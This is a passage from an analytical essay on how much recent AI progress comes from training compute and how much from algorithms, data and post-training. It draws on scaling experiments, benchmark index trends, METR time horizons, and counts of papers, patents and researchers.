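The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the compute of 2023 requires extending the line by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that they dominate is more credible than the figure of 3,360.

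The LSTM's line is probably less reliable than the transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning at larger sizes might make the LSTM's line steeper and shrink the transformer's advantage. The team tried a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the single-layer one.

Anson Ho accepts that the results support scale-dependence but does not think they settle the matter. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the difference in slope might change at untested scales. He also objects that the study doesn't measure the effect of data experimentally and omits post-training, two areas where developers have recently put much of their effort.

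Leaving out data may also explain an apparent conflict between Gundlach and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small models have gained little from new methods, perhaps 20-fold in total at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas Mertens and colleagues found that methods mattered most for smaller models. But the small models that Mertens and colleagues studied used around 10²¹ FLOP or more, and some were efficient because they were distilled from a larger model. An ablation of network components would not measure any of that gain.

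### Experiments with data

Data is hard to test by ablation because losses measured on different collections of text aren't comparable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They trained models from scratch using combinations of seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years.

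At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. This supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), at least for small models.

The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times multiply to about 44. They describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores at one compute budget, but this does not mean that the savings in compute must multiply.

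They also warn against applying the ratio to frontier models. A small model has limited capacity, so careful selection of its training text matters a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. The benefit of data improvements can thus shrink with scale, whereas the benefit of the transformer grows. Small experiments may also understate the value of model research because, as Patel and Han point out, much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from failing.

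Post-training has no comparable curve of gain against compute. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning to depend on scale, because a model too weak to solve any problems by itself would receive no rewards to learn from.

### Methods that hold small models back

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call a method compute-independent if it helps by a similar factor at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until training uses a lot of compute. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts, and 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods produced smaller gains, about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding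 and layer normalization.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) puts the compute-dependent share of historical gains at perhaps 99 percent. Measured in logarithms, the estimates give 86 to 89 percent, close to the 88 percent found by Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought thinks they should not, and cites two studies that estimate a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, both rising with compute. Reclassifying the twofold gain alone would raise the compute-dependent share of the 3,360-fold total to about 97 percent.

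Sanderson and colleagues also trained models at two sizes for 50,000 steps each and measured how soon each variant matched an unmodified model:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

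(Multi-query attention saves memory, mainly when a trained model is answering. FlashAttention performs the same calculation with less movement of data inside the chip, so it saves time but no arithmetic.)

The first two methods made the smaller model less efficient and had almost no effect on the larger one's efficiency. This fits the idea that their benefits depend on compute, but neither method produced a gain at either size, so the experiment did not reach the scale at which they are supposed to help. The other methods fit the label "compute-independent" less well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

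Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the published numbers contain an inconsistency. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the researchers' definition.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of progress on limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company that U.S. export controls kept from buying the most advanced chips. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its final training run took 2.788 million chip hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million on the superior H100, or 11 times as many.

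Sanderson and colleagues credit three of DeepSeek's methods in particular: a mixture of experts, a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, and mixed-precision arithmetic. They grant that the comparison is rough. The two companies used different chips and training data, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a company could get close to the frontier despite export controls, but weaker evidence that methods can replace compute. The reported chip-hours for the final training run alone equal about 1,900 chips running for two months, so DeepSeek was short of hardware only compared with its largest rivals. Josephson adds that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

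### What it costs to develop a method

A method that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 methods used to train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each method, it adds up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Training the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, about 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training compute. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute because they do the same calculations more efficiently. Some of these needed many chips instead. ZeRO, for example, spreads a model's training across machines and needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

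Among methods that needed training runs, development compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). This was faster than chips became cheaper but slower than the fourfold to fivefold annual growth of frontier training compute, so developing a method took a shrinking share of the compute used in the largest training runs. Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with eight H100s.

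These costs cover only published successes. They leave out failed experiments, methods that companies kept secret, earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests at scale, which may cost the most. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Tom Davidson, as Josephson reports, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has. Barnett's trend supports Josephson's point that experiments are getting larger. If the growth continued, the median method that needs training runs would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by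 2028. However, the experiments in a cataloged paper can use more compute than its idea required.

### Who gets the credit

In the six-year example above, compute alone would have given the laboratory a factor of 4,096, and the new design alone a factor of 10. Together they gave about 750,000, which is 18 times the product of the two. The laboratory gained that extra factor of 18 only because it had both. On a logarithmic scale, research accounts for 39 percent of the total if we credit the extra factor to research, and 17 percent if we credit it to compute.

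No experiment can decide between 39 and 17 percent, because the two figures result from different accounting choices, but experiments can help with narrower questions. If the laboratory's compute had stayed at its original level, it would have kept the tenfold gain but lost the extra factor of 18. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if nobody had invented the transformer, matching the models of 2023 would have taken 352 times as much compute, which is about four years of growth at the recent pace.

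Discovering a new method may also depend on compute. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method becomes harder to overlook as training runs grow, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. This argument fits Chinchilla's split better than the transformer. In the small experiments, the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so researchers could find it with modest hardware. Chinchilla's split gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its value became clear only after developers began training much larger models.

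It seems fair to credit research with the transformer and with its advantage at the scale where researchers found it. The later growth of that advantage came from compute. If most software progress since 2017 came from advantages that grew with compute in this way, it could have stayed fast for years without any rise in the number of important inventions, and the number of papers and patents need not have grown at the same rate.

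## Benchmark scores over time compared with training compute

Each of OpenAI's main models up to GPT-4 used far more training compute than the one before and scored much better, so it is hard to tell from them whether compute or research mattered more. Recent results are more informative because, since 2024, the highest scores have often come from models that were not the largest.

### Scores since GPT-4

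The fit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index uses only benchmark results, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so comparing the index with compute is not circular. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores mean anything. These are some of the record scores that Epoch AI lists, with the latest from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*:

| Model | Release | ECI |
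|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

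The record score barely rose in the year after GPT-4. That part of the series is also the least certain, since GPT-4's score has a 90 percent interval of 121 to 130.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in a longer series of 149 models, from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they met, and the best fit was at April 8, 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterward, an increase of 85 percent that Epoch AI rounds to 90. When it resampled the data, the 90 percent interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

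The estimated date of the bend is hard to explain by reasoning models, because the first of them appeared later, in September 2024. But the early date may result from requiring the lines before and after the bend to meet. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini came out, and the two lines, extended backward, cross in about February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow jumps would therefore put the bend in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

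The acceleration could also be a false positive. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, ran a similar test on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and they detected an acceleration in 38 percent of them. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three measures: the ECI, a combined mathematics index, and a measure of task length from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On a fourth measure,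 WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts. It calls this length the model's time horizon. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 39 minutes for o1 and 137 minutes for GPT-5.

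METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it used a revised task set with more long tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March then lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

The choice of tasks accounts for part of this speed-up. In the January figures, GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, although neither model had changed. The ratio between their horizons rose from 26 to 61, and the implied doubling time between their releases fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

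The strongest models also complete nearly all of the tasks, so there are only a few failures from which to estimate the task length at which they would fail half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the estimate was 289 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI trends, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

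The two measures agree closely where both work. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. But both measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

The latest estimate covers only Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated November 5, 2026, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

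### How much of the yearly gain compute explains

A tenfold increase in compute adds about 9.2 points to a model's ECI score, based on Ho and colleagues' average for the three Llama families. That average was 0.39 units on their original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since refitted the index, but it reproduces GPT-4.5's current score to within a point.

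If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it should add 9.2 × log₁₀ 4.5, or about 6 points. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which leaves 8. The result depends on which Llama family supplies the slope:

| Slope taken from | Points for ten times the compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year left over | Software progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 4 times a year |
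| Average of three families | 9.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7 times a year |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 30 times a year |

With any of these slopes, compute growth explains about half of the recent gain or less. But with the average slope, compute growth would explain all of the earlier trend of 6 points a year, leaving nothing for research. That can't be right if methods and data improved at all between 2023 and 2025.

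Training compute grew more slowly for the models setting the records than for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.7 × 10²⁵. The Claude estimate is based on a remark by Dario Amodei about the model's cost. This increase in compute of less than a third should have added 1 point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4.

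Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The central estimate is three times GPT-4's compute, which should have raised the score by 4.6 points, but GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher. Even at the top of the range, compute accounts for only 9 of those points. Over the 29 months between the two models, training compute at the top of the index grew about 1.6-fold a year, and research, data and uncounted compute together added about 8 points a year.

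Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's list, used between five and eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and scored 14.5 points higher than GPT-4. If OpenAI distilled gpt-oss-120b from a larger model, however, that figure excludes some of the compute used to produce it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

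The clearest test compares GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, with GPT-5, which it released that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150.0, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

People at the time read GPT-4.5 as a sign that adding compute had stopped working. In Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" for the company. The newsletter writer tmychow disagreed in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. He drew a line through eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, released within eight months, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should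 gain over GPT-4 from ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above the line.

Both views fit the ECI. Ten times the compute should have added 9.2 points to GPT-4's score, and GPT-4.5 gained 11.4. So compute did what the Llama models predict. But the two models were nearly two years apart, and software progress of three times a year should have added another 8.6 points. Only about a quarter of that gain appeared. GPT-4.5 was disappointing because it got little benefit from two years of research, which fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that it was inefficient for its date and developer. (Their estimate of its compute is almost twenty times higher, which would make the disappointment greater still.)

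If GPT-4.5 was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 used roughly a third as much. Based on compute alone, GPT-5 should have scored 4.6 points lower than GPT-4.5. It scored 12.4 points higher, which is 17 points above the prediction. To match that score with GPT-4.5's methods, OpenAI would have needed about 70 times GPT-5's compute. The factor of 70 is rough because it depends on two uncertain compute estimates and on a slope of score against compute that was measured in much smaller models.

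Epoch AI attributes the gap to post-training. OpenAI chose a smaller model and focused on the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes out a full solution in each attempt, and the compute needed for each token is proportional to the number of active parameters. A model with a third as many active parameters can therefore make three times as many attempts with the same compute.

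DeepSeek's models show the effect more clearly, because the company published enough for outsiders to estimate its compute. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same text-prediction run as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴. The extra 18 percent should have added less than 1 point if it had gone into a larger run of the same kind. R1 scored 139.7, which is 6.6 points above V3's 133.1, and the 90 percent intervals of the two scores don't overlap.

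DeepSeek also improved V3 without having it produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The March 2025 version scored 137.1, 4 points more than the original, and Epoch AI lists both with the same training compute. The gain is consistent with Anson Ho's view, in Epoch AI's newsletter, that improved data explains recent progress at nearly constant compute better than scale-dependent innovations do.

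### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

The scaling laws for text prediction have no terms for reinforcement learning or inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Part of what looks like software progress since 2024 may therefore come from compute that is missing from the formulas.

Reinforcement learning still makes up a modest share of most outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI assumes that o3 used about a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text prediction. A chart shown at Grok 4's launch implied that the model used equal amounts for each, and Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is a compromise between those two ratios. Including reinforcement learning raises the total by about 10 percent for a model like o3 and at most doubles it for Grok 4, and a doubling adds less than 3 ECI points at the usual slope. If each FLOP of reinforcement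 learning had the same effect as a FLOP of text prediction, the extra compute would not explain the acceleration, so developers must have gained far more from each FLOP of reinforcement learning.

Inference compute can differ by much more. A model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP and a 20,000-token answer takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, forty times as much, even though the model's training compute is the same for both.

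OpenAI's "Pro" versions give a rough idea of what extra inference compute buys, because they spend more computation on each answer than the standard versions:

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The differences between the Pro and standard versions are small compared with the yearly gain and have little effect on the long-run trend. The standard versions already reason at length. Less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the Pro versions mostly reached a given score a few weeks or months early. Going from no long reasoning to some raised scores much more than these later additions did.

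The philosopher Toby Ord argues that gains from reinforcement learning and inference are costly. In text prediction, every token of the training text gives the model a correct answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Harder problems need longer attempts, so each piece of feedback takes more compute as the model improves. The developer also pays for inference compute with every answer, but pays for a training run only once.

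A company can also expand reinforcement learning only so far before total compute rises steeply. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of the compute used for text prediction, multiplying it by ten raises the total only 1.8-fold, but the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 could come from the early stage, when expanding reinforcement learning added little to total compute. In that case, progress would slow once reinforcement learning made up most of the total. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

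The ECI doesn't show a slowdown yet. Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to releases up to June 2026, and the line gives 165.3 for early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether that score required a much larger training run. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably go back to using more compute than its predecessor.

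Better algorithms can also change how much a model improves with each unit of reinforcement learning. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho cites training curves from Khatri and colleagues (2025) whose slope changed when the algorithms improved. Ho treats this as another case of scale-dependence. A short experiment could therefore miss most of the benefit, and a company that found the better algorithm would need a lot of compute to gain from it.

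Reasoning models therefore support both explanations, but to different degrees at different stages. The first step owes more to research. R1 needed only 18 percent more compute than V3, and Epoch AI compares the early gains from reasoning models, at least on some benchmarks, to the gain from the transformer. But the method also needed the large models that earlier spending on compute had produced. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. After 2024, companies improved the methods and increased the compute for them at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects without figures for post-training compute.

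A model's training compute also understates the total compute used to develop it. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments, so GPT-5's smaller training run does not mean that OpenAI used less compute to develop it.

### How far benchmarks could exaggerate progress

The unexplained 8 points a year would matter less if the benchmarks overstated the gain. They have several defects, but not all of them exaggerate it.

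Saturation, when the best models score close to the maximum, mostly hides progress. It happens faster when a benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty. In two examples from Epoch AI, going from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 13 ECI points when the questions are similar in difficulty and about 35 when they vary more. At the recent pace, those gains take eleven months and two and a half years, respectively. Somebody who watches only benchmarks of the first kind will see a series of sudden leaps, even when capability rises steadily.

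An index of many benchmarks reduces this problem but is less reliable at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still scored near zero on them. A model that does well on such a test may be rated too highly until more results arrive. That would affect the latest scores more than the trend since 2023.

Flawed questions usually hold scores down. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair 500 faults in real software. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems its models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that repaired every fault properly could therefore score as low as 84 percent,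 and a higher score might mean that the model guessed what the faulty tests required or remembered the expected solution.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports errors in 42 percent of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the Chinese outlet QbitAI puts the best score at about 5 percent in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's at 97.6 percent on the corrected version. The first score is on 50 problems and the second on 43, but the corrections can't account for much of the increase. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems had errors and any right answer to them was marked wrong, correcting them would raise the early score only from 5 to about 9 percent.

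Leaked questions raise scores. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems during training. A model that can solve half of a benchmark without memorization, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of it, would score 60 percent. If the index relied on that one test, the increase would add about 2 or 5 ECI points on the two kinds of benchmark above, which is between two and four months of progress. With dozens of tests, most of them unaffected, the effect would be smaller. Leakage would also have to get worse every year to steepen the trend, because a constant amount raises old and new scores alike.

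Training aimed at the kinds of tasks in benchmarks is harder to rule out, and it need not involve leaked questions. A developer can build thousands of practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The model will improve at those subjects, but not necessarily as much at others. Ho and colleagues found only a small and uncertain advantage on benchmarks that companies choose to report, but benchmarks that companies ignore can still test the same subjects.

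Progress is uneven even within those subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, and 170 on the mathematics index. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The gap could be much wider for work that is hard to check automatically, such as giving advice or judging an argument, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to it.

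If progress on those tasks had stayed at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the ECI would overstate it by 8 points a year, which equals the gain that compute doesn't explain. This is an upper estimate because it assumes the new training has no benefit outside mathematics and programming. Ho thinks that training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical, because some of what models learn transfers to other work, though he says he can't quantify how much.

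## Counts of papers, patents and researchers

If compute growth explains about half or less of the recent gain in benchmark scores, research should explain much of the rest. The number of papers and patents, which are a public record of research, has grown far more slowly than training compute.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest in a yearly series from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts about 102,000 AI papers in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. The yearly growth rates are

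Papers: (258/102)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

Patents: (131,121/3,866)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 29 percent

The table sets these rates beside Epoch AI's estimate for the training compute of notable models, which grew 4.1 times a year.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over eleven years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 9% | 8 years | 2.5-fold |
| AI patents granted | 29% | 2.8 years | 16-fold |
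| Training compute | 310% | 6 months | 5.5 million-fold |

Papers and patents have also slowed. In 2024 papers grew by 6.3 percent and patents by 8.2 percent.

The gap looks smaller when compute is converted into results. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 5.5 million times the compute would cut reducible loss about 16-fold, though this is only an illustration because the formula doesn't describe the networks of 2013. Scaling laws also don't predict how many papers a given amount of progress takes. If software progress held steady at a threefold gain per year, researchers published about 2.5 times as many papers per halving of the required compute in 2024 as in 2013, which would mean the average paper contributed less.

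### One field, several counts

The reported number of AI papers depends heavily on who counts them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gave totals of 200,000 for 2010 and almost 500,000 for 2021. The next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, gave 88,000 for 2010, less than half the earlier figure, and just over 240,000 for 2022.

The 2023 edition included papers in Chinese as well as English. Its data came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which changed its sources and its method of identifying AI papers before the next edition. The 2026 edition uses OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly work, and counts only computer science papers in English. A program identifies the AI papers by comparing titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 topics.

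| Count | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | 2010 to 2021 | 200,000 to almost 500,000 | 9% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | 2010 to 2022 | 88,000 to 240,000 | 9% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2013 to 2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 9% |
| Submissions to AI conferences | 2015 to 2025 | tenfold | 26% |
| Preprints in four arXiv categories | to about 2020 | doubling every 23 months | 44% |

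The three Stanford series show similar growth, although their totals differ by a factor of two. A broader definition adds papers in every year, so much of its effect cancels out in the ratio of one year's count to another's.

The last two rows cover narrower parts of the field. The figure for conferences comes from *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two U.S. senators from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) counted preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without formal publication, in arXiv's categories for AI, machine learning and neural computing. By 2023 these categories received more than 4,000 papers a month, according to *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024). That rate equals more than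 48,000 papers a year, about a fifth of Stanford HAI's total for 2023.

The faster growth is partly real, because machine learning grew faster than older branches of AI, and Stanford HAI's total still includes thousands of papers a year on logic, knowledge-based systems and evolutionary computation. It probably also reflects more researchers posting preprints, which raises the number on arXiv even when nobody writes more papers.

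Two groups can get different answers from the same catalog. Stanford HAI classes 40.9 percent of the 2024 computer science papers in OpenAlex as AI. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*) also used OpenAlex and put AI's share at over 55 percent by 2025. They sorted papers by OpenAlex's topic labels, and their AI category includes QR codes, banknote recognition and educational robotics.

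Language models have recently made papers easier to write, which weakens the link between the number of papers and the amount of research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's use in science, cites Kusumegi and colleagues' analysis of 2.1 million preprints, in which adopting a language model was associated with a 24 to 89 percent rise in output, depending on the field and the researcher's background. Some of the growth in paper counts since 2023 may therefore reflect more writing rather than more research.

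These differences are all far too small to close the gap with compute. Even at 44 percent a year, the number of papers would grow only about 53-fold in eleven years.

### What patents record

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Patent offices check that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, but not whether it makes AI more capable. Stanford HAI describes three AI patents: a Chinese system that divides computing resources among services, an American one that maps hazards near infrastructure, and a headset display that uses machine learning to build a stereoscopic view. All three apply machine learning to a product, and none would reduce the compute needed to train a language model.

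A company that finds a better training method also has good reasons not to patent it. The patent would show rivals how the method works, and the company could hardly tell whether rivals were using it in their own data centers. Patents therefore probably record the spread of AI into products better than they record software progress.

Patent examination often takes two years or more, so most patents granted in 2024 describe inventions from the early 2020s or before. This delay can't explain why patents grew more slowly than compute, because a constant delay moves the whole series to later dates without changing its growth rate, and compute was growing fast in the earlier years too. The delay does mean that the data include almost no inventions connected with reasoning models.

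China accounts for 74 percent of the patents granted in 2024, up from under 20 percent about a decade earlier. Without China, the 2024 total is about 34,000. If China's share in 2010 was below a fifth, patents elsewhere grew by 17 to 19 percent a year, compared with more than 40 percent in China. Much of the 29 percent growth worldwide therefore comes from China, where standards and incentives for patenting differ from those elsewhere.

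Citations give a different ranking, with U.S. patents receiving 52 percent of all citations to AI patents from 2010 to 2024 and Chinese patents receiving 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese patents have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American ones. But inventors mostly cite patents from their own country. Older patents have also had more time to collect citations, and the United States had a larger share of those. Stanford HAI also notes that other researchers question whether citations measure a patent's technological importance at all.

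### Counting researchers

The number of researchers is a more direct measure of research effort, but the available counts are poor. Stanford HAI uses figures from Zeki Data, a company that identifies AI researchers and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 Zeki found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries listed have about 523,000 in total, but the list leaves out a large part of the field because it doesn't include China, which publishes the most AI papers.

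Lu and colleagues found 5.3 million people who had written at least one computer science paper since 1990. Many were probably students who published once and left research. Conference attendance is a better measure of current interest. About 101,000 people attended the large AI conferences in 2025, including some 26,000 at NeurIPS, the biggest. Online attendance makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

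A headcount also gives the same weight to a doctoral student with one graphics chip and a company researcher with thousands. Experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, so the companies' research effort can grow quickly while the number of researchers barely changes.

### Research that companies do not publish

Paper counts would understate research if the most productive researchers had stopped publishing. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, and universities made one on their own. But companies wrote only about 11 percent of AI papers in 2024, so most papers come from institutions that now build few notable models.

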